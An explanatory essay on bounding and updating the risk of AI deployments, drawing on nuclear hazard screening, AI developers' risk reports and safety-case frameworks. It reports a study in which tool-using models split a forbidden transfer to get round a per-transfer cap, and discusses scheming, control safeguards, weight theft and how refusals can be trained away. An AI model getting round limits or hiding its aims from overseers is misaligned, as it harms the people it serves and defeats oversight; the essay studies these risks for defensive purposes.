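# Updating risk bounds for AI deployments when evidence about hazards and environments changes

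## What a risk bound is and what can change under it

A risk bound is a claim that the probability or frequency of some harm is no higher than a stated level while stated conditions hold. Nuclear engineers rely on such claims for very rare accidents, and AI developers now make similar ones about their models, usually in words such as "very low" rather than numbers. The people who must approve a system can compare the bound with a limit without knowing the actual size of the risk. The bound applies only while its conditions hold, and for an AI system these change often as developers retrain the model, customers connect it to new software, and safeguards are added or removed.

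Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to process invoices from suppliers. The agent reads each invoice and drafts a payment, which a clerk checks and sends. The company has argued that the agent is very unlikely to cause a loss of more than a million dollars, because it rarely drafted a badly wrong payment in tests and because the clerk would stop nearly all of the bad drafts. Then the company gives the agent a tool that sends payments directly, without changing the model or its instructions.

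The argument no longer holds, because half of it relied on the clerk, who now has nothing to check. The half about testing is also in doubt, since the company tested an agent that could only write drafts, and a model may behave differently once it can act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared two open-weight models with and without tools, using the same requests and rules, in a simulated bank that capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. In the paper's illustration, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 and cited the cap, but with a transfer tool it sent $1,000 twice. Llama 3.1 broke no rule in its text-only answers. With tools, it attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 63 percent of plain requests and 85 percent of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment.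 The corresponding rates for Mistral 7B with tools were 0 and 76 percent, though it had already given some rule-breaking advice without tools. Both models are weak by 2026 standards and the study covers a single task, so the company shouldn't apply these percentages to the invoice agent. But it also can't treat a low rate of bad drafts as a ceiling on the rate of bad payments.

### The parts of a bound

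The *hazard* is the source of possible harm, here the agent directing more than a million dollars to the wrong party. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which the hazard could occur, such as invoices per year. The *deployment environment* is everything around the model that affects its risk: users, tools, permissions, networks, safeguards and connected systems. The clerk belongs to it. The annual risk from one hazard is then a product of three factors:

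$$R = N \times p \times q$$

$N$ is the exposure in a year, $p$ the probability of the hazard per task, and $q$ the probability of harm once the hazard has occurred. Strictly, $R$ is the expected number of harmful events in a year. The probability of at least one such event is at most $R$, even if the tasks depend on one another, and is nearly equal to $R$ if the tasks are independent and $R$ is small.

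An *estimate* comes from putting the analyst's best guess in each place. A *bound* comes from putting in a pessimistic value, one high enough that the analyst can defend the claim that the true value lies below it. With round numbers for the original arrangement, where the clerk still sends the money:

| | Best guess | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure ($N$), invoices per year | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
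| Hazard per task ($p$) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm given the hazard ($q$) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Annual risk ($R$) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The estimate is one large loss in 10,000 years and the bound is one in 100 years. If the company's limit is one in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, the bound passes. The distance between the bound and the limit is called the *margin*, and here it is a factor of five. The company doesn't have to defend the values in the middle column, only the claim that none of the three values on the right is too low.

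Each of those values depends on facts about the model or its environment. A fact of this kind that must be true for the bound to hold is a *validity condition*, such as "a clerk checks every payment". The payment tool removes that check, so without a new argument about what else would stop a bad payment, the only safe value for $q$ is 1. The bound then rises from 0.01 to 10 large losses a year. The company has no useful bound until it finds a better argument, even though nobody expects 10 such losses a year.

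Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the model Claude Opus 4, lists conditions of this kind and the circumstances that would put each in doubt. One condition is that monitoring lets staff see the model's behavior. A deployment would put this in doubt if it opened one of the listed paths to catastrophe and fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing. Such lists matter because a single failed assumption can invalidate an entire assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current assessments for often failing to document or justify their assumptions.

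The multiplication is easy to get wrong in two places. First, $q$ has to describe cases where the hazard has occurred. A clerk may catch 999 of 1,000 ordinary mistakes and still miss a skilful forgery, which is the kind of document likely to have fooled the agent. Second, the formula covers only one path to harm. If there are several, the analyst bounds each and adds the results, so the total leaves out any path that nobody listed, however large its risk. This is largely why new tools can invalidate a bound. They can open paths to harm through abilities the system already had. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates a system's capabilities from its affordances, meaning the access and permissions that let it use them. A model that can write a persuasive email does no harm by email until someone connects it to a mail server. Permission to create cloud accounts and manage credentials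 could let it acquire computing resources or widen its own privileges.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 splits risk in a similar way, into the probability that misalignment occurs (roughly, that a model pursues ends its developer would reject), the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says this is an accounting identity, true but useful only to someone who can measure the factors. That objection is serious for an estimate but weaker against a bound, which needs only a defensible ceiling for each factor, not a measured value. However, most of the ceilings in Anthropic's report are verbal, and there is no agreed way to multiply "unlikely", "low" and "likely to be mitigated". A reader can therefore check each judgment separately but not the conclusion.

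### Why analysts bound rare hazards instead of estimating them

The simplest reason is a lack of events to count. A company that has never lost a million dollars through its agent has no such losses from which to estimate a rate, and even a long run of tasks without a failure only sets an upper limit on $p$. For novel events of low probability and high impact, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than precise probabilities. In its 2025 report, Anthropic declined to give a precise figure, saying that its staff did not understand the paths to harm well enough to agree on one.

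Another reason to use a bound is that it takes less work than a full analysis, which models every significant path from hazard to harm and gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each step. For events that strike a nuclear plant from outside, such as aircraft impacts and chemical releases, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Methods for external event screening quantification* places a bounding analysis between an initial screening and the detailed study, so that analysts do the detailed study only for the hazards that need it. A bound is often enough to make the decision. If the company will deploy the agent at any risk below 0.05 a year, it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.01 or 0.0001.

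The gap between a bound and the true risk matters for other decisions. Suppose the company also worries that the agent will leak suppliers' bank details, and bounds that risk at 0.005 a year, half its bound of 0.01 for wrong payments. If the true values are 0.0001 for payments and 0.004 for leaks, leaks are 40 times as frequent, and a manager who spends the safety budget in order of the bounds will spend it on the wrong problem. The higher bound may only reflect thinner evidence. Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2025. It judged the leaking of sensitive information to be the path it had guarded least well, but said it could not confidently rank the paths when it considered severity as well as likelihood. Adding bounds together can also overstate the total risk. Ten hazards bounded at 0.01 each give a total of 0.1, twice the company's limit, even if the real total is tiny, and at that point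 some of the full analysis becomes worth doing.

A harder problem, specific to AI, is that a bound needs a value the model will not exceed, but tests mostly show the least it can do. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task can do at least that much, and one that fails might have done better with a different prompt or further training. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) all set lower bounds on capability. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was not highly confident it had drawn out Opus 4's full ability at sabotage, so it also relied on other evidence, such as the model's visible unreliability on long tasks and its similarity to earlier models. That approach is reasonable, but it makes the pessimistic value a matter of judgment, which a later test can overturn.

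### Four kinds of change

The *model* can change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining and refreshed data among the modifications that can invalidate earlier evidence. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low" but higher than for previous models. It had also rated the risk from Opus 4 as "very low" the year before. A verbal rating can stay the same while the risk rises, and a reader who follows only the rating will miss the increase.

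A change in the *environment* alters what surrounds the model but not the model itself. The payment tool is one example, and a missing safeguard is another. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Any bound on biological misuse that assumed the filters were on did not cover those chats, whatever the model's own tendencies were.

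*Knowledge* about the hazard can change while the system stays the same. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. An incident can reveal that an old rating was too confident even if the danger has not grown. The knowledge may also come late. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's own incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. An analyst who finds such an incident has to record both when it happened and when it was discovered, because the bound failed on the first date and every decision made between the two relied on it.

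Last, the *limit* can change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more specific ones, and that the new threshold for novel biological weapons considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. The same model with the same evidence can therefore pass or fail depending on the wording. He expects developers to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. Shared limits are also unsettled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but reports that the corresponding work on biology lacks key expert estimates. If the invoice company's limit were cut from 0.05 to 0.005, a bound of 0.01 would no longer meet it. The true risk might still be far below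 the new limit, but the company would need to justify a tighter bound to show that.

### Three responses

After any of these changes, an analyst can *leave the bound alone*, *absorb* the evidence, or *recompute*. Leaving it alone is right when the evidence affects no validity condition and stays within the pessimistic values. For example, if the company counts 700,000 invoices in a year, the bound still holds because that count is above the company's best guess but below the million it allowed for.

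Absorbing evidence means changing an input while keeping the argument behind the bound the same. If the count is 2,000,000, the company doubles $N$, the bound rises to 0.02, and the margin falls from a factor of five to two and a half. This correction is wrong if other inputs change too. One clerk with twice as many drafts may check each of them half as well, which would change $q$ as well as $N$. Small changes also accumulate. Ten successive updates that each raise the risk by 20 percent multiply it by about six, which is more than the original margin, though no single comparison with the previous version would have caused alarm.

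Recomputing means redoing the argument because a validity condition has failed or the margin may be gone. It is necessary for the payment tool, and would also be necessary for 6,000,000 invoices, which put the bound at 0.06. The new argument may be less pessimistic, use better evidence, or rely on a new safeguard. If it fails, the company has to change the deployment.

The provisions of Anthropic's 2025 report fit these terms fairly well, though the report does not use them. The company judged that the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.1 met the stated conditions, so the report covered that model without revision. For a newly fine-tuned model, one option was to rerun part of the alignment audit and the capability assessment and keep the conclusion if the findings were no more worrying than those for Opus 4. An improvement in reasoning much larger than three months of progress at the early-2025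 pace would call for a full revision and new approval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside the report's conditions.

Recomputing takes time, and the company can't rely on the old bound in the meantime, so it may have to restrict use until the new argument is ready. Anthropic allowed small-scale use of a new model before its assessment was complete, provided a person closely supervised anything the model could do in the real world. The invoice company can easily restrict use in a similar way by switching off the payment tool and giving the drafts back to the clerk, which restores the condition the old bound depended on.

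## How nuclear risk analysts screen rare hazards and reopen the question

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide which rare hazards need a full analysis and when to reconsider one they have set aside. Much of this work concerns external hazards, which begin outside the plant, such as floods, aircraft crashes and solar storms. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, starts from a list of about 68 of them, too many to model in detail. Analysts therefore drop what they can by simple reasoning and compare most of the rest with a limit on the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the fuel in the reactor.

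### Three stages of screening

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes three stages of hazard analysis: initial screening, bounding analysis and detailed analysis. The scheme grew out of experience with older reactors. In the 1980s, contractors working for the NRC reviewed published risk assessments and found that only earthquakes, floods, fires and extreme winds contributed more than negligibly to plant risk.

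The initial screening requires no calculation. EPRI's guide gives four reasons for dropping a hazard, and *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) applies similar reasons to the country's two nuclear sites, Tihange on an inland river and Doel on a tidal one.

| Reason for dropping a hazard | Belgian example |
|---|---|
| It cannot occur at the site | A tsunami at Tihange |
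| It develops slowly enough for staff to act | An infestation of rodents |
| The plant's design already allows for something worse | Hail, which does less damage than tornado debris or an aircraft crash |
| It cannot damage the equipment that shuts the reactor down safely | Fog |

Each of these reasons depends on a condition that could fail. The Belgian rule for slow hazards applies only if somebody monitors them, and the rule for distant hazards covers only the next few decades. Some distant hazards also take work to dismiss. Volcanic ash can matter up to 300 km from a volcano, and Germany's West Eifel volcanic field lies about 125 km from Tihange. Golovchuk and Van Opstal dropped the hazard only after finding that most of the ash from an earlier eruption there had landed near the volcano, and that the prevailing wind at Tihange made a large deposit unlikely. Analysts are also supposed to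 walk around the plant and its buildings to confirm that the site matches what the screening assumed.

A hazard that survives these tests goes to the bounding analysis, where the analyst multiplies two pessimistic numbers:

$$\text{core damage frequency} = f \times c$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the hazard per year and $c$ is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage once the hazard has struck. In the invoice example, $f$ corresponds to $N \times p$ and $c$ to $q$. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), an analyst can drop a hazard if a demonstrably conservative analysis puts its core damage frequency below $10^{-6}$ per year. The analyst can also drop it if the hazard the plant was built to withstand has a mean frequency below $10^{-5}$ per year and $c$ is below 0.1. The second test implies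 the same limit, since $10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$.

The screening threshold of $10^{-6}$ a year comes from a judgment about what counts as small. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) traces it to $10^{-4}$ a year, the highest total core damage frequency at which the NRC still accepts risk calculations that a plant voluntarily uses to justify changes. A hazard below $10^{-6}$ contributes less than 1 percent of that total.

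Some hazards need a stricter limit because a slight increase in their severity can make the consequences much worse. Water just below the top of a flood wall does no damage, but a few more centimetres could flood the safety equipment. Engineers call this a *cliff edge*. Near one, a small error in the estimated flood height can determine whether the analyst expects the equipment to flood, so the analysis needs a larger margin for error. EPRI's guide calls for a lower limit in such cases but doesn't give a number. In Belgium, analysts can normally drop a hazard if its frequency is below $10^{-6}$ a year, but the limit falls to $10^{-7}$ near a cliff edge or where they have found a possible weakness in the design.

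The round numbers can give a false impression of rigour. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) surveyed practice in six countries and several international bodies, and found that analysts almost never considered uncertainty when deciding whether to screen out a hazard. For a rare hazard, the median, the mean and an upper bound can be far apart, so two analysts with the same data and the same limit may reach different decisions depending on which figure they use. Many of the documents surveyed also gave a limit without explaining it. For example, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency lets analysts drop a group of linked hazards that contributes less than 10 percent of the corresponding risk from failures inside the plant, but gives no technical basis for the 10 percent.

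Dropping hazards one at a time also hides their total risk. If all 68 on EPRI's list were just under $10^{-6}$ a year, together they could contribute nearly $7 \times 10^{-5}$, most of the $10^{-4}$ against which each was judged small. Real hazards are mostly far below the limit, but analysts can't check the total unless they have kept the bounds. The NRC's guidance on fires inside a plant deals with part of this problem. When analysts drop an area of the plant on numerical grounds, they keep its bound and add it to the final fire risk. Areas they drop on qualitative grounds get no further analysis, so there is no number to add.

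Analysts study in detail only the hazards that remain after screening. For high winds, they estimate how often each wind speed occurs at the site and how likely each speed is to break each piece of equipment, and they identify which combinations of broken equipment and human error lead to core damage.

### When the limit moves and the hazard does not

A contribution of $10^{-6}$ a year is small for a reactor whose risk from internal failures is $10^{-4}$, but not for one whose risk is $10^{-6}$. The NRC therefore asks analysts to lower the limit for new designs with much lower risk. For a reactor at about $10^{-6}$, the same 1 percent rule gives a limit of $10^{-8}$. Fiely and colleagues, who all work for the reactor vendor Westinghouse, argue that this creates a lot of work for little benefit. Their examples show how a screened hazard can need new analysis even though the hazard itself hasn't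 changed.

The first hazard is a strong solar flare, which can induce currents in transmission lines and cut a plant off from the grid, perhaps for a long time if transformers fail. Fiely and colleagues sort flares by strength and ignore the weakest, which occur regularly and have little effect. Moderate flares, stronger than the one in March 1989, occur an estimated 0.01961 times a year, or about once in 51 years. They would cut off outside power without damaging other equipment that matters to the analysis. If that happens, a new reactor's chance of core damage is about $10^{-6}$ or less.

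Large flares, beyond anything on record, might also disable the plant's instruments and controls. Nobody has observed one in 400 years, but a frequency of zero would be absurd, so the analysts use a standard statistical rule that adds half an event to the count:

$$\frac{0 + 0.5}{400} = 0.00125 \text{ a year}$$

With a conditional core damage probability of $10^{-6}$ for both groups, the total is

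$$(0.01961 + 0.00125) \times 10^{-6} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-8} \text{ a year}$$

This result is almost 50 times lower than the old limit of $10^{-6}$ and about twice the new limit of $10^{-8}$. An analyst could use it to drop solar flares from the analysis of an older reactor, but would have to refine it for a new one.

Refining the estimate is harder than adding up its terms. The 400-year record is mostly of sunspots, but a flare far larger than any on record would need spots big enough to see with the naked eye, and observers noted none. The half-event rule gives a mean, and a 95 percent upper bound from the same empty record would be six times as high. The conditional probability matters even more. If it were below about $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ for both groups, the total would pass. But Fiely and colleagues use the same $10^{-6}$ for large flares as for moderate ones, although large flares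 also disable instruments. If the right value for large flares were $10^{-5}$, they alone would contribute $1.25 \times 10^{-8}$ and fail the limit. These uncertainties decide the result at a limit of $10^{-8}$, though they made no difference at $10^{-6}$.

The Belgian figures show how much the result depends on the limit. For two older reactors at Doel, Golovchuk and Van Opstal assumed a severe solar storm every 150 years and a 1 in 10 chance that it would seriously affect the plant. They calculated a core damage frequency of about $10^{-7}$ a year, roughly five times the figure for the new reactor. The Belgian analysts' limit for dropping a hazard was also about $10^{-7}$, so the new reactor's figure is well below the limit used at Doel, although it exceeds the new reactor's own limit.

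Meteorites are a similar case, but with a larger disagreement. Fiely and colleagues estimate how often an object of each size hits the Earth, then multiply by the share of the Earth's surface from which an impact would produce winds of at least 100 miles an hour at the plant. They count any such impact as core damage. An object 25 to 50 metres across hits the Earth about once in 115 years. Its damage radius is 24 km, so it would have to land within about 1,800 of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, which gives $3.1 \times 10^{-8}$ a year. They report a total of $6.15 \times 10^{-8}$ for all sizes, although the rows of their table add up to about $6.6 \times 10^{-8}$. Both totals are more than six times the new limit and far below the old one.

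Golovchuk and Van Opstal had dismissed the same hazard in a few lines. They considered only objects of about 100 metres or more, because smaller ones lose nearly all their energy in the atmosphere, and they treated the plant as a target with a radius of 1 km. With one such impact somewhere on Earth every 5,200 years, the frequency at the plant is about $1.2 \times 10^{-12}$ a year. For objects of 100 to 200 metres alone, Fiely and colleagues use a damage radius of 50 km and get a figure more than 4,000 times as high. They admit that their wind threshold of 100 miles an hour is cautious, since new plants can probably withstand stronger winds. Golovchuk and Van Opstal's radius, by contrast, looks too small, because their own paper puts moderate blast damage to ordinary buildings as far out as 24.8 km. Both frequencies are below a limit of $10^{-6}$ a year, so nobody had to find out which was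 more accurate.

A meteorite more than 1.5 km across could cause destruction around the world, so it makes little sense to multiply its frequency by the chance that it lands near the plant. Fiely and colleagues acknowledge that doing so may be optimistic. Without that reduction, meteorites this large alone contribute $7.1 \times 10^{-7}$ a year.

| Hazard | Core damage frequency per year | Limit of $10^{-6}$ | Limit of $10^{-8}$ | Proposed limit of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
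|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | Passes | Fails | Narrowly fails |
| Meteorites | $6.15 \times 10^{-8}$ | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Meteorites, with the largest counted as worldwide | Almost $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The limit in the last column is one of three remedies that Fiely and colleagues propose. They would set the limit at 1 percent of the reactor's risk from all hazards together, instead of internal failures alone. For Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, the total is $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ a year, mostly from earthquakes and fires, so the limit would be about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. This hardly solves the problem, since neither of their worked examples passes. Oddly, a plant with worse fire protection would have a higher total, and so a looser limit for meteorites. They would like the limit to stay fixed when analysts update the risk model.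 That would save work, but the limit could then stop matching 1 percent of the reactor's estimated risk.

Their other two proposals are better argued. One is to stop refining the frequency of events that would destroy the plant whatever its design, because a more precise figure can't help anyone improve the plant. The other is to exclude the part of a hazard that would devastate a continent or the whole world, since a reactor accident would add little to the harm. They give the example of a super-eruption at Yellowstone. One estimate puts its frequency at $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ a year, too high to ignore on that basis alone, but within 60 miles of the volcano almost nothing would survive for a reactor accident to harm.

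A vendor has an interest in doing less analysis, and Fiely and colleagues give no figures for the work it would save. But the Nuclear Energy Agency, which does not sell reactors, had already raised a related idea in 2019. It suggested that if a risk model leaves out pandemics and large asteroids, analysts could argue for leaving out much rarer events too. The argument is strongest for events that are disastrous everywhere and weaker for a regional disaster such as a volcanic eruption, because people outside the devastated area could survive the eruption and still be exposed to radiation from the plant.

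### How a screened hazard comes back

The change of limit is easy to notice because it comes with a new reactor design. For a plant that is already running, somebody has to look for reasons to reopen a decision. EPRI's guide describes screening results as a snapshot and lists several reasons they should be revisited. Analysts review new information about hazards every year and screen a hazard again if the data change its likely frequency or intensity. They also revisit earlier decisions when climate projections change either estimate, for example when extreme rain is expected to become more likely. A new factory or a change in land use near the site may also require re-evaluation.

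A new edition of a standard is another reason to look again. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), the 2022 edition of the main US standard for these risk models was a substantial revision, while the 2024 edition made mostly editorial changes. Only a substantial revision is likely to require much new analysis, so an analyst needs to read what changed before deciding how much to redo.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 forced a much larger re-examination. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, a combination of external hazards directly caused the accident and far exceeded what either the plant's owner or the regulator had expected. The plant had an approved safety basis, but the hazards went beyond it. US plants had assessed their external hazards in the early to mid-1990s, and many updated those analyses after Fukushima because the NRC requested re-evaluations.

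European regulators also revised their shared requirements in 2014, and the Belgian study was part of the work that followed. It screened out most hazards but kept four groups: earthquakes, external flooding, loss of outside power and loss of the main heat sink, the body of water that carries away the plant's heat. The last group includes events as different as jellyfish, river ice, drifting debris and a ship striking the water intake. An analyst might dismiss each of them alone, but Golovchuk and Van Opstal put them together because they all threaten the supply of cooling water. Grouping hazards by consequence makes it harder to overlook a large risk by splitting it into small ones.

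Analysts may also need to reconsider a screened-out hazard when a plant's other risks fall. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that plants have become safer against internal failures since the 1990s and external hazards now account for a larger share of the remaining risk. Flooding that once contributed 1 percent of a plant's risk may contribute 10 percent after engineers have fixed the pumps and valves, even though floods have not become more common.

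Besides these occasional reviews, analysts routinely update the risk model. The NRC gives three reasons why the calculated risk may change: new operating data on equipment reliability, changes to the plant or to how staff run it, and better methods. It expects analysts to collect new information and to consider the cumulative effect of changes made between updates. Holders of combined licences, which cover both construction and operation, must also upgrade their models every four years until the plant shuts down permanently. The upgraded model must cover the events and operating modes in the standards then in force.

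The NRC separates *maintenance* of a risk model from an *upgrade*. An upgrade introduces a method that the plant's reviewed model did not use before, uses an old method in a different context, or makes the model subject to requirements that did not apply at the last review. Everything else is maintenance. Replacing a pump's failure rate with a newer figure calculated in the same way would normally be maintenance, while adding a new way of modelling operators' mistakes would be an upgrade. An upgrade needs a peer review by qualified people, preferably none of whom did or supervised the work under review. Maintenance does not need one because reviewers have already examined the existing model's methods and the plant's staff have shown that they can use them, neither of which is true of a new method.

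This distinction resembles the one between absorbing evidence and recomputing a bound, but they don't match exactly. The NRC's depends only on whether the method is new. A newer failure rate could double the calculated risk and still count as maintenance, while a new method would need review even if it left the risk unchanged. An analyst defending a bound also has to ask how large the change is, because a doubled input can use up the margin without any change in method. The NRC handles size separately, by requiring analysts to deal with changes that would affect a decision before they use the model to make that decision.

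### What carries over to AI

Much of this procedure would work for AI with few changes. The invoice company could list the ways its agent might cause harm, drop those that are impossible with the agent's current permissions, and bound the risk of the others. It should record why it dropped each hazard, so that it can tell which changes would reopen the question. If the company dropped "the agent sends money to a criminal" because the agent had no payment tool, then giving the agent one puts that hazard back on the list. Where it dropped hazards because their bounds were low, it should keep those bounds so that it can add them up. It could also group hazards by consequence, as the Belgian analysts did. For example, a forged invoice, a stolen password and a software bug could all cause a wrong payment.

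The walk around the plant also has a counterpart in inspecting the system as people actually run it. Such an inspection should find discrepancies like the biological-weapons filters that were off for eleven months of contractor chats. Peer review of new methods would also help, for instance when the company replaces the clerk with a second AI model that checks payments. The company may have good data on clerks but no experience of estimating how often one model misses another's mistakes.

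AI analysts should also consider hazards with shared causes. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes a screening rule for sites with several reactors, under which analysts can't drop a hazard that could affect every reactor at once, such as a loss of outside power. Many AI deployments use the same model, so a flaw in it can appear at thousands of customers at once. Analysts can therefore infer little about the total risk from a bound that looks acceptable for one customer.

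A fixed review schedule like the nuclear industry's is too slow on its own for AI deployments. A reactor stays on the same site for decades, so an annual review of hazards and an upgrade every four years can keep up with most changes. The invoice company can connect a payment tool in an afternoon. Anthropic's first incidents of 2026 went undetected for about three months, which is long enough for an AI developer to change the model, its tools and its users. Developers have therefore begun to tie reviews to changes in a model's abilities or access.

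The evidence is also different. An estimate from 400 years of sunspots works because the same sun threatens the plant now. When the invoice company changes its agent, it can't simply add the old agent's record of safe operation to the new agent's. It needs a reason to think the two agents are alike in the respects that matter.

The largest difference is that most natural hazards don't react to defences. A higher flood wall doesn't change the size of the next flood, but a person who finds one route to misuse blocked will look for another, and an AI agent pursuing a goal may do the same. Such a hazard can become more frequent once somebody finds a method that works, and it tends to occur where the safeguards are weakest. The pessimistic values for $f$ and $c$ then depend on each other and on what the defender does. Nuclear risk models don't solve this problem. The NRC excludes sabotage and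 other malicious acts, the closest nuclear parallel to deliberate misuse, from the human failures that these models cover.

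## Writing a bound for an AI deployment so that it can be updated

Like a nuclear analyst's screening record, an AI developer's written argument for a bound should show which facts the bound depends on. Those facts vary with the kind of argument, so a new tool may invalidate one kind without affecting another.

### Four kinds of bounding argument

An *inability argument* is the claim that the model can't cause the harm, whatever its users ask for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low" on this ground alone, because the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to fully automate research. A more capable model would invalidate this argument, and better tools or prompts for the same model might too.

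An inability argument can also fail because it overlooks a path to harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an example involving *scheming*, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. The argument was that scheming could do no harm unless the model was stealthy and understood its own situation, but there was no proof that every path to harm required both. The complete safety argument closed this gap by going through the paths separately and adding safeguards.

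In a *control argument*, the analyst accepts that the model could cause harm but claims that safeguards or isolation would prevent it. The clerk who checked the invoice agent's payments was a control, and the low value of $q$ depended on him. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example with three parts: restrictions keep the system from using its dangerous capabilities, nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and nobody will steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The theft condition matters because a thief could run a stolen copy without the clerk. Control arguments suit cautious analysts because they work even if the model has bad aims. They fail when someone removes a safeguard, finds a way around it or gives the model new access.

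In an *alignment argument*, $p$ is low because the model has no tendency to cause the harm, even if it could. The evidence comes from watching the model in tests and in use, so the argument is weak for situations that nobody has observed. For example, Anthropic found mildly concerning behavior from Opus 4.6 in a test designed for another purpose, and had not expected it based on its main alignment tests. Retraining can also invalidate the argument. Anthropic warns that even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's alignment significantly.

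Refusal training supports an alignment argument, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists it as support for the claim that a system can't cause serious harm however people modify it. But a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and further training can remove the refusals. Anthropic trains versions of its models that refuse less often, to measure what a thief or a determined misuser could get from them.

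Finally, in a *comparison argument*, the developer claims that a model is no riskier than another it has already judged safe. This gives an upper bound on $R$ without requiring a separate value for each factor.

### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out criteria for such a comparison. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. It covers *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

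A developer may treat a model as a *safe reference model* for one of these risks if it meets three criteria:

- The model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or it has passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer can see enough of the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
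- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

A second model then counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
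- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access or safeguards could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. The benchmark criterion is the easiest to check, but it covers only capability, and two models with equal scores may behave very differently. The last criterion covers behavior, but it counts only *known* differences, and a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer. Samwald and colleagues partly compensate by requiring a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

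These rules handle a change of tools well. For comparisons, the Code treats each version of a model separately, and changing the tools or safeguards creates a new version. If the invoice company followed the same rules, it couldn't call the agent with the payment tool similarly safe to the agent without it. The rules also seem to prevent a long chain of comparisons in which each model is slightly riskier than the last, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemptions has not.

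A comparison also fails if the reference model turns out to be unsafe. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. It may have to act sooner, because Samwald and colleagues allow continued use only while the risk is acceptable.

### Why a capability test is not a ceiling

Inability arguments suffer most from the fact that tests show only the least a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time *elicitation*, an attempt to draw out a model's full abilities, as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse.

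One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 shows how much the setup can matter. The model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation, and Anthropic took a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With a new *scaffold*, the software that manages a model's steps and tools, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, more than double its result with the standard setup, so the standard result must have been below 214. An analyst who ran only the standard test would have reported a margin below the 300-fold threshold that a change of scaffold could remove.

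One remedy is to test more thoroughly. Samwald and colleagues require developers to put at least as much skill into eliciting a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it would, and to test it with the tools it will have when deployed. Developers can also give the model more computing time or fine-tune it for the task. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

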